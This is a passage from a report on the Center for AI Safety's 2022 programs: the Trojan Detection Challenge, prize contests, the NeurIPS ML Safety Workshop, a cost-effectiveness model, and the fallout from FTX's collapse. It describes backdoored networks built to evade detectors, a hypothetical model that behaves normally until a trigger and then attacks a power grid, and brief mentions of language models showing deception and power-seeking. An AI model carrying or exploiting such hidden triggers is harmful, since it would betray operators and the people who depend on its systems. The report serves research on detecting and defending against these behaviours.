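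| Final round | Detect trojans built with an evasive method | $3,000 | 60.3% | 100% |

Teams could start on July 19. According to the detection track's page, *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), they could submit up to five sets of answers a day for practice networks that did not count toward the final ranking. The test phase opened on October 17, and the competition closed on November 5.

Several rules helped teams without much computing power compete. In the detection and analysis tracks, teams could not train extra trojaned networks, since that would have favored those with the most computing power. The organizers relied on entrants' honesty and then checked the winners' code. Teams could also apply for $100 in computing credits, and in each track of the first round, the best team that received credits was eligible for a $500 award.

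### What the competition showed

In the final round, the organizers built new trojans using the method with which a team at Nanjing University of Science and Technology had come second in the evasive track. Two of the three standard detectors did no better than guessing on these, but two teams distinguished the trojaned networks from the clean ones perfectly. One was Di Tang's team, which had won the evasive track.

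The team from Exness, an online trading company, won the main detection track with a simple method. For many of the networks, it calculated summary statistics for each layer's parameters, then trained a basic model to use those statistics to predict whether a network had a trojan. The organizers had expected this to be difficult because a network contains far more numbers than an image does. They concluded that attackers may struggle to insert a trojan without substantially changing the parameters.

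That is encouraging for defenders, but contestants in the detection track had 1,000 labeled networks to learn from, half of which contained the same kinds of trojans as the test networks. Someone who downloads one suspicious model has no such collection, and no one could supply hundreds of confirmed examples of the treacherous turn that CAIS ultimately hoped to detect. A $500 award for the best method using fewer than 50 training networks was closer to the practical problem.

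The evasive track's scoring had a flaw. If a detector scores 40%, a defender can reverse its verdicts and get 60%, so an attacker should aim for 50%. The organizers rewarded the lowest score, which encouraged entrants to go below 50% on two of the detectors. Mazeika and his colleagues say the winning trojans still beat their own after accounting for the flaw. A grantmaker could have discussed such a problem with researchers halfway through a project, but contestants follow the published score.

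Publishing better trojans could also help attackers. The organizers answered that they had limited this track to small networks for recognizing digits, and that defenders were better off knowing whether undetectable trojans were possible.

The competition drew 193 teams, and 70 of them made a total of 1,210 submissions. Seven teams took the fifteen top-three places, and two of those teams, Exness and HRI, took eight between them. Some of the successful contestants clearly had experience in the subject. A joint team from Purdue and Rutgers, for instance, combined two detectors that researchers at those universities had already published. US government researchers had been running a separate trojan competition since 2019.

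The Exness team looks more like an entrant that a prize might attract from outside the field. But spending a few months on a competition is not the same as changing careers, and one would have to look at what the team's members did from 2023 onward to tell whether they kept working on safety. First-place teams were invited to help write the paper on the results, which gave them at least one publication in the field.

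### Larger prizes for less settled problems

The Trojan Detection Challenge was one of the smallest contests that year. In an issue devoted to prizes, CAIS's ML Safety Newsletter announced several larger ones:

- A forecasting competition offered $625,000 for models that predict world events, such as whether North Korea would launch a long-range missile by a certain date. It used Autocast, a benchmark of such questions. A warm-up round worth $100,000 ran until February 2023.
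- An uncertainty-estimation prize offered $100,000 for models that recognize when a moral question is ambiguous. Such a model could act cautiously or ask a person to step in. The first round was open until the end of May 2023.
- The Inverse Scaling Prize offered $250,000 for tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. Its last round closed in October 2022.
- A benchmarking competition, which the newsletter said it would describe in its next issue, was to offer $500,000.

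The contests rewarded different kinds of work. Entrants in the forecasting and uncertainty competitions tried to improve a score that somebody else had chosen, as in the trojan challenge. Entrants in the Inverse Scaling Prize looked for tasks on which models did steadily worse as they got larger. Larger models usually predict text better, so such a task may reveal a flaw in how companies train them. Entrants needed only to think of a good test and write enough examples, not to train a large model. In one successful task, models had to end a famous saying with an unexpected word, and larger models were more likely to finish the saying from memory. The organizers later published eleven tasks from the contest.

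The benchmarking competition paid people to create new benchmarks. If Hendrycks and Mazeika were right that a good benchmark can attract a whole community to a problem, one winning entry could have influenced far more research than the best trojan detector. A new benchmark is also much harder to judge than a detector. The organizers of the trojan challenge could rank teams automatically, but judges of a benchmark have to guess whether other researchers will use it and whether better scores on it will make AI safer. CAIS later offered $250,000 for benchmarks in a contest called SafeBench.

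The forecasting prize was the hardest to reconcile with Hendrycks's condition about capabilities. A government that can foresee a war may make better decisions, which is why *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* would count forecasting as systemic safety. But a model that predicts wars well has to read the news, weigh evidence and reason about causes, and a company could use those abilities in other products.

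CAIS offered three best-paper awards at the 2022 European Conference on Computer Vision for work on attacks that go beyond tiny changes to an image, including kinds the defender has not seen before. A year earlier, Hendrycks and his coauthors had identified such attacks as a neglected part of adversarial robustness.

The newsletter also advertised an FTX Future Fund essay competition for work that informed the fund's assumptions about the future of AI. It offered prizes of up to $1.5 million, thirty times the total prize fund of the trojan challenge.

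### The ML Safety Workshop

*Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops* (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that NeurIPS accepted 63 of 106 workshop proposals. NeurIPS scheduled 48 workshops in New Orleans on December 2 and 3, and 15 online a week later, including the ML Safety Workshop.

Hendrycks organized the NeurIPS workshop with Victoria Krakovna, Dawn Song, Jacob Steinhardt and Nicholas Carlini. The workshop took its four topics (robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety) from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a paper that Hendrycks, Steinhardt and Carlini had co-written. The organizers wrote in a forum post that, to their knowledge, theirs was the first workshop at a top ML conference to emphasize and explicitly discuss existential risk.

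The claim was more about openness than subject matter. Sedghi and her colleagues' list for the same year includes workshops on changes between training data and real use, robustness in sequence models, and monitoring systems after deployment, so researchers in those areas already had a workshop to attend. Neither those workshops nor this one mentioned existential risk in their titles. The description on NeurIPS's *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety* page refers only to "long-term and long-tail safety risks." As with CAIS's mission statement, effective altruists received a more explicit description.

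The organizers of the NeurIPS workshop offered $50,000 for the best papers and another $50,000 for papers whose authors explained how their work could help reduce catastrophic or existential risk. To qualify, the explanation had to engage with existing arguments about these risks or with strategies for reducing them. The deadline was September 30.

The workshop ran for seven hours on December 9. It had six half-hour talks, two 45-minute poster sessions, and a discussion among the speakers. Most of the talks were on established research subjects. Sharon Li spoke about how models behave on data unlike their training data, Dorsa Sadigh about robots, and David Bau about editing the knowledge stored in a model. David Krueger, who had co-written *ARCHES*, discussed ways people fail to specify what they want a system to do. The last talk, by Sam Bowman, was called "What's the deal with AI safety?",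 which suggests that the organizers expected newcomers.

They accepted at least 50 papers, some by people well known in the alignment community. Hobbhahn, who had published his advice on talking to academics that October, was an author of two. One was a survey of about 1,000 American workers, who disagreed strongly about moral questions such as abortion but generally supported settling them through democracy or a debate among well-meaning experts. He and his coauthors took this as evidence that people might accept an AI system aligned to such a procedure rather than to anyone's particular beliefs.

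*ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety*, a newsletter published on the day of the workshop, highlighted several other papers. One team traced the parts of a language model that identify who receives something in a sentence. Another found that reading a debate did not help people answer questions better, a discouraging result for researchers who hoped to supervise AI systems by having them argue with each other. A third showed that someone could alter a network to defeat a popular method for seeing what its parts respond to.

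Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse, Lewis Hammond and Alessandro Abate won one of the best-paper awards, according to the University of Oxford's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop*. Their paper was about side effects in reinforcement learning. A robot that gets rewards only for cleaning a room has no reason to avoid breaking a vase. The Oxford group studied penalties based on how much an agent changes its surroundings, and how to set them so that the agent avoids damage but still finishes the job. Skalse and Abate had at least two more papers at the workshop, including one proving that some natural goals can't be expressed as a single reward to maximize.

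### What authors put on an X-Risk Sheet

Authors could write a risk analysis using the X-Risk Sheet, the template at the end of Hendrycks and Mazeika's paper from that June. In its first part, they explain how their work is supposed to reduce existential risk. They name the dangers it affects directly and any wider factors it improves, such as the cost of adding safety features, and describe a future situation in which it could prevent a great loss of life. They then tick boxes for possible weaknesses, such as results untested on leading models, methods that depend heavily on reliable human supervision, and methods that make a system less useful.

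In the second part, on capabilities, authors explain why their work improves safety more than it improves general ability, and give one way it could speed up AI progress or bring dangers sooner. Further boxes cover whether the work helps with general goals such as reasoning, planning or efficiency.

A contestant from the trojan challenge, for example, could write that a detector lets operators screen a model for hidden behavior before they give it control of anything important. The scenario might be an AI system that acts normally until it receives a signal and then attacks a power grid. Finding a trojan doesn't make a model better at its job, so the part on capabilities would be easy to write. But an honest author would have to tick the box for results not shown on leading models, since the challenge used small image classifiers. The author might also mention that an attacker could use the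 detector to test new trojans.

Researchers could fill in the whole sheet after finishing their research, without believing what they wrote. A team with a paper on image recognition could add two pages and compete for the $50,000. But they would have had to read some of the arguments about extinction and apply them to their own work, which readers of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* could easily avoid. When CAIS modeled the workshop's benefits in 2023, it assumed that entrants' submissions were not significantly more relevant to safety than what they would have written anyway, and that any gain would come from a small shift in their later research.

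### Two meetings in New Orleans

The workshop took place online the week after most researchers had left New Orleans, so people had few chances to meet by accident. Two informal events during the main conference partly made up for that.

The first, on November 28, was a daylong AI Safety Unconference for up to 100 people. Orpheus Lummis and Mauricio Luduena organized it with CAIS, with funding from Nisan Stiennon. *AI Safety Unconference NeurIPS 2022* invited participants to lead half-hour discussions or give ten-minute talks. The rest of the day was for meals and private conversations, which people could arrange through an app. Similar events had taken place in 2018 and 2019, before most of the programs for recruiting ML researchers existed.

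*NeurIPS 2022*, a list of conference events, records that Lummis and Krueger also hosted an ML Safety Social at the convention center. It was probably on the evening of November 29. Anyone at the conference could walk in, whereas people had to apply for the private unconference. The social was therefore a better way to reach people who were only curious, though it required much less commitment from them. The Center for AI Safety counted roughly 300 researchers at each of the two later socials it helped organize, at ICML and NeurIPS in 2023.

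### Two workshops on the same day

Another online workshop, Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning (TSRML), took place on the same day as the ML Safety Workshop. Its organizers invited papers on any aspect of trustworthy ML, so researchers who studied attacks on models could have gone to either. TSRML's *Call for Papers* set a deadline of October 5, five days after ML Safety's, and allowed work that had also been submitted to other workshops. An author with a finished paper on robustness could enter TSRML with very little extra effort, and would have had an audience for it even without the ML Safety Workshop.

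Many of the ML Safety papers fit that description. Of the first 40 on the program, about a dozen are on attacks on models or defenses against them. Eight or nine are on subjects closer to alignment, such as how to specify goals, define deception, or avoid side effects. A few have no obvious connection to safety, such as one on recognizing categories with few training examples and another on estimating the effects of treatments.

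None of those 40 abstracts mentions existential risk, so a colleague who read only the abstracts would have seen a fairly ordinary ML workshop. The papers may still discuss it elsewhere, since CAIS gave its awards for analyses in an appendix.

The most promising recruits were researchers who usually published on topics such as robustness and had never written about existential risk before adding an analysis of it to compete for the prize. CAIS could have checked whether this changed their plans by comparing their next few papers with those of similar researchers who went only to TSRML. Hobbhahn and Krueger would not belong in that comparison, since both had been working on AI safety before the workshop existed.

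## CAIS's estimates of research gained per dollar, 2023

CAIS commissioned a model of how much safety research each kind of program would add per dollar, to help decide which kinds deserved more money. It published the results and code in July 2023. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* covers three programs for people already working in ML, and *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers four for students.

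### A year of research as the unit

The model measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work done today by a research scientist of average ability for the ML field, at the peak of their productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. Other work counts for more or less than its hours. The model adds up each participant's work over the 60 years after a program starts:

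QARYs per participant = E × A × ∫₀⁶⁰ H(t) × R(t) × P(t) × D(t) × S(t) dt

- E is scientist-equivalence, the value of an hour of this person's work compared with an hour of a research scientist's.
- A is ability compared with the average ML researcher.
- H(t) is the amount of research the person does at time t, where 1 is full-time.
- R(t) is the relevance of the topic, where adversarial robustness is 1.
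- P(t) is productivity compared with the person's own peak.
- D(t) is the time discount, which makes later research count for less.
- S(t) is the probability that the person still works in AI.

CAIS calculates this total with and without the program and multiplies the difference by the number of participants. It then divides the result by the cost in millions of dollars to get the cost-effectiveness.

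CAIS illustrates the method with a hypothetical program that spends $100,000 on 100 average researchers who would otherwise spend their whole careers on topics that CAIS considers irrelevant to safety. The program gives each researcher a 1% chance of working on adversarial robustness instead. If everyone stays in AI at full productivity and later work counts as much as earlier work, the expected gain is 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 QARYs per researcher. This adds up to 60 QARYs for the program, or 600 per $1 million.

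### The results

The model treats every program as if it had not happened yet, so the benefits are averages over uncertain outcomes.

| Program | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| NeurIPS ML Safety Social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Prize for research on power aversion (hypothetical) | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| Workshop with smaller awards (hypothetical) | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
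| NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Baseline: one scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Baseline: one doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| ML Safety Scholars | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

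The student group is a composite of expensive, intensive groups at top universities. The Atlas Fellowship was a ten-day program for high school students, mainly about rationality. It ranked last, but that is a poor guide to its overall value, because its organizers were too busy to discuss the assumptions with CAIS and the model counts only the technical safety research it produced.

In the two baselines, a funder pays a talented researcher to work on trojans instead of something irrelevant to safety. CAIS estimated that all three programs for professionals produced more research per dollar than either baseline, and that ML Safety Scholars produced less.

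### Why the social came first

The social cost about $15 per participant, compared with $200 for the workshop and $300 for the Trojan Detection Challenge. If every participant had gained the same 0.6 QARYs as in the hypothetical program, the social would have scored 34,000 and the workshop 3,100. The final gap between them is slightly smaller, so nearly all of it comes from the cost of attracting each person. CAIS also counted participants generously, including anyone who stayed at the social for more than five minutes or watched one complete presentation at the workshop.

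Weighting participants by seniority widened the gap between these events and the Trojan Detection Challenge. CAIS counted a professor as ten scientists, and a research engineer or doctoral student as a tenth of one. These weights more than doubled the scores of the social and the workshop, where CAIS expected many professors, and cut the challenge's score by more than half, because many of its contestants were engineers. A doctoral student's weight rises to 0.67 after graduation, an average over the jobs they might get. Professors' influence on their students is a good reason to give them a high weight, but CAIS could as easily have chosen five or twenty instead of ten.

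The model also favors people who can do research soon, because CAIS valued research a year from now 20% less than research today. At that rate, a year of work done ten years from now is worth about 11% of a year of work today. Sixty years of steady work add up to about 4.5 years of work today, so this discount alone would reduce the invented program's 60 QARYs to 4.5.

CAIS chose the rate because new research topics often grow exponentially, so people who start early face less competition and influence more of those who follow. It guessed that one branch of interpretability would have had about 20% more researchers by 2023 if the branch had started a year earlier, and thought even 30% was plausible. Someone who believes the best safety research has to wait for more advanced models would choose a lower rate, perhaps a negative one. CAIS replied that language models already showed forms of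 deception and power-seeking that researchers could study, and that good benchmarks would remain useful even if the models changed.

The discount, together with smaller adjustments for productivity and for people leaving AI, reduced the scores of the three professional programs about 14-fold and those of ML Safety Scholars and the undergraduate stipends about 50-fold. A student starting the third year of college might finish a doctorate eight years later, when a year of research would be worth 17% as much as one today.

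The stipends scored 18 times as high as ML Safety Scholars, a difference that age doesn't explain. The stipends reached about three times as many students per dollar. CAIS also thought they did more to improve students' chances of becoming researchers, which accounts for another factor of about three. Most of the rest comes from CAIS's belief that ML Safety Scholars had relatively little effect on what its students would later study.

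### The assumed change of topic

The model needs some estimate of how a program changes people's research. CAIS counted trojans as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, and research on making models averse to power as a hundred times as relevant. It assumed that scientists, professors and doctoral students in the Trojan Detection Challenge already spent half their research time on trojans and the other half on topics with a relevance of 0.1, for an average of 5.05. It then assumed that the challenge would redirect 2% of all their later research to trojans. Half of that 2% was on trojans anyway, so the average rises only slightly:

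0.98 × 5.05 + 0.02 × 10 ≈ 5.15

The gain is about 0.1, and it lasts for the rest of their careers. CAIS assumed that the engineers didn't change topic at all.

For the social, the published code assumes a gain of about 0.05. CAIS's figures imply around 300 attendees with an average seniority weight of 2.2. Treating 60 years of work as 4.5 present-day years, as before, roughly reproduces the published result:

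300 × 2.2 × 0.05 × 4.5 ≈ 150 QARYs

This is half a QARY, or 1,000 hours of a scientist's work, for each person who stayed longer than five minutes. A commenter who had examined the code found that surprising, and also noticed that the code seemed to divide the total gain among 400 attendees but use an expected attendance of about 312. The commenter suspected that one of the numbers was wrong.

CAIS did not observe any of these changes. If benefits are proportional to the assumed shift in topics, though, it is easy to work out how much smaller the shift could be before a program only equaled the scientist baseline. For the workshop,

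3,300 / 170 ≈ 19

so the shift could be about one nineteenth of what CAIS assumed. For the social, it could be about one 170th. The Trojan Detection Challenge has much less room for error, since it would fall to the baseline if its total benefit were a bit less than half the estimate.

The shift assumed for the social is equivalent to one or two of the 300 attendees permanently switching from an irrelevant topic to one like trojans. To match the scientist baseline, the social would need only about a 1% chance of causing one such switch. The shift assumed for the workshop is equivalent to about four switches among roughly 570 participants, and the workshop would need about a 20% chance of causing one to match the baseline.

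Those odds don't seem demanding, since a conversation at a conference can lead to a joint paper and then to a new specialty. But a move counts in full only if it lasts and would not have happened otherwise. Someone who works on safety for two years and then returns to their old topic provides about a third of the modeled benefit. Many people who attend an event called the ML Safety Social are probably already interested in safety, and some might have moved into the field anyway.

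### How strong the baselines were

One reader was puzzled that paying a scientist for one year could produce 84 years of research. The authors confirmed that they had assumed trojans were ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness and that the funder had picked someone ten times as able as the average ML researcher, which together multiplied the estimate by 100. Small deductions for the discount and productivity reduced that to 84. If the funder had picked an average scientist, the result would have been about 8 QARYs, or 17 per $1 million, slightly below ML Safety Scholars.

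The doctoral student gets the same factor of 100. The authors gave a rough calculation in the comments:

100 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 5 × 0.5 = 12.5

Here 0.5 is the student's productivity compared with its later peak, 0.1 is the weight for doctoral students, 5 is the number of years, and the last 0.5 is the average discount. More exact values lower the total to 8.7.

Another reader later found that every ability setting in the published code was equal to one, and asked where the factor of ten came from. Nobody in the thread answered. The factor must enter the calculation somewhere, since the published figure of 84 depends on it, but an outsider who tried to change it would have had trouble finding it.

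In the model, the baselines also stop producing benefits when the funding ends. A student who has spent five years becoming an expert on trojans returns to irrelevant work, while someone who attended a social may keep a slightly altered research agenda for 60 years. This comparison is hard to defend. If the student instead stayed on the topic after graduating, with the model's average weight of 0.67, later work could add up to about 98 QARYs, before deductions for lower productivity or leaving AI. The score would then rise from 35 to as much as 430 per $1 million, above the Trojan Detection Challenge but still well below the social and the workshop.

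### Where the guesses came from

CAIS called its assumptions "first-pass guesses." Most came from people with experience of the programs, after "a short moment of thought." CAIS then adjusted them to make them consistent and settle differences between those people and its own staff. It acknowledged that this was not a robust way to estimate the change in research topics, even though the final results could differ more than a thousandfold between two plausible views of how relevant different topics are.

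A commenter on LessWrong asked how CAIS had estimated the number of researchers that the social and the workshop converted. Oliver Zhang, posting as ozhang, explained the part of the calculation that covered people who submitted papers to the workshop. It started with about 107 papers. Practitioners thought that without the workshop, around 3% would have been on topics 100 times as relevant as adversarial robustness, 30% on topics ten times as relevant, 30% on equally relevant topics, and most of the rest on topics a tenth as relevant. Zhang gave the average relevance as 3.41, but the figures he listed average about 6.3, so he either misstated one of them or left out a step.

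The practitioners then estimated what the workshop would add:

| Relevance of topic | Expected papers | Share that would not have existed otherwise |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.05 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 4 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 30% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives a total gain of 9.45, or about 0.09 for each of the 107 papers. That is within the range of 0.05 to 0.1 that CAIS gave for the lasting effects of its programs. More than half of the total comes from the first row, a one-in-twenty chance of a single paper on a subject such as power aversion. If the practitioners had put that chance at one in a hundred, the total would have been over 40% lower.

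Zhang agreed that the process was far from perfect and said that CAIS would want to survey participants before and after future programs. He also argued that these guesses had little effect on the ranking, because the assumed changes in topic differed only about twofold between programs, while cost per participant differed about twentyfold and average seniority about sevenfold.

The commenter was not satisfied, because CAIS had shown only that the ranking stays the same if the number of people each program converts changes by the same proportion, and those numbers might not change together. If workshops converted 100 times as many people as socials, the workshop would rank above the socials. The commenter still didn't know why the practitioners believed what they did, and thought outsiders could learn little from the model beyond the practitioners' intuitions.

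This seems right for the social and the workshop. Submitting a paper takes weeks and attending a social takes an evening, so a large difference in their effects is at least as plausible as a twofold one. If the workshop changed each participant's research ten times as much as CAIS assumed, and CAIS's estimate for the social was right, the workshop would rank slightly higher.

A commenter on the student analysis similarly complained that it was hard to tell which numbers came from surveys or other evidence and which were CAIS's own views. The commenter also asked whether CAIS had changed its programs because of the results.

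### Comparing assumptions and counting recruits

The model is more useful for finding the source of a disagreement. Two people may argue about whether to fund undergraduates or professors because they disagree about how urgent the research is. With a very low discount rate, the undergraduate stipends become the best program, ahead even of the social. Among the student programs, the student group ranks first at very high discount rates, because it includes doctoral students, and ties for last at very low ones.

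In one of CAIS's hypothetical programs, cutting the workshop's awards by $75,000 reduces its cost by about two thirds but its benefit by less than a third, because the model assumes that many people would submit papers even for less money. This result is useful if the assumption holds, and CAIS could have tested it by offering smaller awards the next year.

The power-aversion prize might have produced less in practice than CAIS estimated. CAIS modeled it as a smaller version of the Trojan Detection Challenge on a topic it considered ten times as relevant, and estimated that it would gain about 19 times as many QARYs. But in 2022 CAIS had found too little experimental work on power aversion for a lecture, so organizers would first have had to invent a task that could be scored. The model assumes they could do this as easily as for trojans.

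Although the scores are given per $1 million, a funder could not spend that much on socials and gain as much research per dollar as from one $5,200 social, because only so many researchers at a conference have a free evening. CAIS expected the workshop to scale better, and concluded that a funder with a large budget would want several kinds of program. The social's estimate was also sensitive to assumptions about cost. Only about half its budget varied with attendance, and in one test higher labor costs left no money for participants.

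Comparisons with other organizations are harder still. Sam Holton, who assessed AI Safety Camp for Arb Research, tried to convert its results into QARYs in a forum discussion. If each new researcher cost $30,000 and produced ten QARYs, the camp would produce 333 QARYs per $1 million. Holton lowered this to about 75 after learning about the 20% discount and assuming that only half the recruits became scientists. Holton also treated all the new researchers' work as equal in relevance to work on adversarial robustness. If they worked on trojans, CAIS would multiply the answer by ten, and the camp's estimate would exceed the Trojan Detection Challenge's.

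CAIS invited people who disagreed to publish their own models. In September 2025, contributors to the forum thread *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* were still explaining why AI safety had no equivalent of GiveWell, which recommends charities partly by estimating their cost-effectiveness. One contributor said that Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, does use such estimates for AI safety.

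The QARY totals don't measure how many ML researchers changed fields. The social's 150 QARYs could represent a tiny change in the work of 300 people, one or two complete changes of topic, or a partial change by a single professor. CAIS also put the change into the model as an assumption, whereas Arb Research looked up what the camp's participants had published. CAIS recommended that future assessments also look at participants' research, comparing it before and after a program with that of a control group.

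## The loss of funders and what became of each program, November 2022 to 2026

FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, six days after the Trojan Detection Challenge closed and four weeks before the ML Safety Workshop. The Future Fund stopped making grants, and people who had already received grants might have to repay them. Within a year CAIS lost its other large funder, Open Philanthropy, which made an exit grant, a final payment that gives an organization time to find new donors.

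### What the Future Fund had paid for

The FTX Future Fund opened in late February 2022. It reported that by mid-June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 in AI worth $20 million (FTX Future Fund, 2022).

Much of the money for recruiting researchers and students came from regranting. The fund gave more than 100 people budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to give away. Its staff checked their choices mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved them within 72 hours. That speed may help explain how CAIS could announce a program for a hundred students only a few weeks before it began. The regrantors' choices included:

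- up to $490,000 for ML Safety Scholars, which in the end cost about $330,000
- $50,000 for the prizes in the Trojan Detection Challenge
- $30,000 for the three best-paper awards at the European Conference on Computer Vision
- more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 for university students to spend a summer on research or study, mostly in AI safety

The fund also held an open call for applications, through which it gave $1.5 million to Lionel Levine, a Cornell mathematician, to work on alignment theory with students and collaborators. That was about three times the most it had promised to ML Safety Scholars.

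The open call attracted more than 1,700 applications, and the fund accepted 69 (4%). Its staff had hoped to hear from capable people outside their own circles, such as technology founders who had read a book about existential risk. Most of the applications that interested them came instead from effective altruists or people already working on the fund's priorities. The fund had run into the same difficulty as the Cambridge course, despite a large budget and a publicity campaign. Regranting did better at finding unfamiliar people, although more than half of the regrantors had not made a grant by June.

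### The bankruptcy estate's claim

When a company goes bankrupt in the United States, its estate collects what is left for its creditors. The estate can sue to recover gifts the company made in the previous two years while insolvent, even if the recipients did nothing wrong. FTX owed its customers billions of dollars, so charities that had taken its money had reason to worry.

On October 25, 2023, the FTX estate asked a federal bankruptcy court in Delaware for a subpoena requiring CAIS to provide information about its payments from FTX and any contracts. The estate said the payments totaled at least $6.5 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit* says they were made between May and September 2022 and quotes the estate's complaint that CAIS had rejected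 its request. The estate could have used the subpoenaed documents to decide whether to sue for the money.

The first three grants in the list above total at most $570,000, less than a tenth of the $6.5 million. But the Future Fund wrote its update in June, and FTX kept paying CAIS until September. The larger prizes that CAIS announced that year could account for some of the difference, but the purpose of most of the money isn't public.

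CAIS could not have repaid it all in late 2022. Intellispect's copy of CAIS's tax filing for that year, *Center For Artificial Intelligence Safety Inc*, lists total assets of $5.94 million on December 31. Donors had restricted how or when CAIS could spend all but $1,560 of its net assets.

CAIS reported $6.66 million in contributions for 2022, but its filing doesn't name the donors. Either the FTX payments or Open Philanthropy's first two grants, which come to $6.59 million, would account for almost all of that, so the total can't include both in full. Open Philanthropy may have paid after the end of the year, or another organization may have received some of the FTX money and held it for CAIS. If most of the contributions did come from FTX, CAIS still had most of the money when FTX failed, because it spent only $817,000 in 2022.

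The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies alignment theory, had received a $1.25 million grant from FTX. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC announced that it would return the grant because the money morally, if not legally, belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. ARC had spent little of it, and other supporters were willing to make up the loss. ARC thought the decision was harder for organizations that had already spent their grants on projects they would not otherwise have started. It returned the money in 2024, minus its legal and administrative costs.

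Other recipients settled. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) returned all its FTX money. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed several of effective altruism's main organizations, paid the estate about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received. The estate sued Lightcone Infrastructure, which had helped Redwood run its first bootcamp, and the Center for Applied Rationality in May 2024, according to PacerMonitor's list of filings in the case, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024).

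The estate does not appear to have sued CAIS. It generally had until November 2024 to bring such claims, unless a recipient had agreed to extend the deadline. The claim may have lapsed, or the two sides may have settled privately, since the estate had to put only its larger settlements on the public record. It is therefore unclear whether CAIS kept the $6.5 million and how much the collapse cost it.

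The FTX estate became less aggressive over time. In a report on another of its settlements, the American Bankruptcy Institute explains that rising cryptocurrency prices and the estate's stake in Anthropic had made it less urgent to recover money. Anthropic's growing value may therefore have eased the pressure on AI safety charities. *FTX Ends 6 Suits Over Political Donations In Ch. 11* (Wittenberg, 2025) reports that the estate also agreed to drop its claims to roughly $28.75 million in donations to political groups.

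### Open Philanthropy's support for CAIS

Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to CAIS between November 2022 and October 2023.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---:|---|
| November 2022 | $5,160,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $1,433,000 | Philosophy fellowship, robustness workshop and prizes at NeurIPS 2022 |
| April 2023 | $4,025,729 | General support |
| October 2023 | $1,866,559 | Exit grant |

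The grants total about $12.5 million, almost twice what the FTX estate said CAIS had received from FTX. They were for general support, so CAIS could spend them on whatever part of its work needed money most. The first came in the month that FTX failed, so CAIS was not left without money. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022) doesn't mention FTX, so the funder may have been considering the grant before the collapse.

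The second grant may have replaced FTX's money more directly. Open Philanthropy says part of it was for prizes in safety-related competitions at NeurIPS 2022, but doesn't name them. The Future Fund had promised the prize money for one such competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge. The ML Safety Workshop had another $100,000 to award. If nobody had replaced the money, contestants who had already done the work would have been the first to lose out.

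Open Philanthropy ended its support for CAIS six months after its second general grant. It made an exit grant meant to cover about a year of operations, and its brief public record gives no reason for the decision. CAIS's work had changed. Open Philanthropy described it as technical research and field-building in November 2022, and as research, field-building and advocacy in April 2023. But Open Philanthropy knew about the advocacy when it made the April grant, so advocacy alone would not explain the decision well.

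The exit grant and the subpoena request came in the same month. CAIS was about to lose its largest known donor while another donor's creditors were investigating whether CAIS owed them millions. There is no evidence that either event caused the other.

### CAIS without its first two funders

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) found other funding. Its web page *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, which includes research from September 28, 2026, also advertises courses and a fellowship. By then, CAIS had outlasted the Future Fund by almost four years and Open Philanthropy's exit grant by almost three.

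CAIS's later finances are less clear. Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a profile on a website about nonprofits, lists revenue of $10.2 million and a budget of $7.2 million for the "2024 filing year." That budget is almost nine times what CAIS spent in 2022 and almost four times the exit grant. If the exit grant was enough for a year of operations, Open Philanthropy must have assumed a much smaller organization or counted only part of CAIS's costs.

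The figures could be for 2023 or 2024, because nonprofits file each year's tax return the following year. According to Impala's summary, which ChatGPT wrote, no single funder provided half of the revenue. Open Philanthropy's three grants from 2023 total $7.3 million, or about 72% of the $10.2 million in revenue, so the claim fits 2024 better. If the figures are for 2024, CAIS raised more than it spent in the first full year after the exit grant, but the evidence for that year is weak because it depends on one sentence written by ChatGPT.

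The named funders include the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust. Both hold accounts for donors who recommend where the money should go, so the original donors may have been new to CAIS or may have supported it before. Cause IQ also lists an undated grant of $909,000 from Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give away part of what they make from their companies.

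Impala lists Good Ventures among CAIS's funders in 2025, but a delay in the tax data is at least as likely an explanation as renewed support after the exit grant. Cause IQ didn't add the November 2022 grant until July 2024, about 20 months later. Open Philanthropy's page for that first grant links to the other three but to no later ones, though the page doesn't claim to be complete. The largest grant Impala lists for 2024, at more than $1.9 million, is also close to the size of the exit grant. The safest conclusion is that CAIS survived on a wider group of donors, with no firm evidence that Open Philanthropy resumed funding it.

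### Where each program stood

Most of the programs survived the FTX collapse in some form, some under a different organization. The dates below are those of the latest evidence.

| Program | Outcome | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML Safety Scholars | Ended | July 2023 | CAIS called it discontinued |
| Introduction to ML Safety | Replaced | Late 2026 | CAIS promotes two broader courses |
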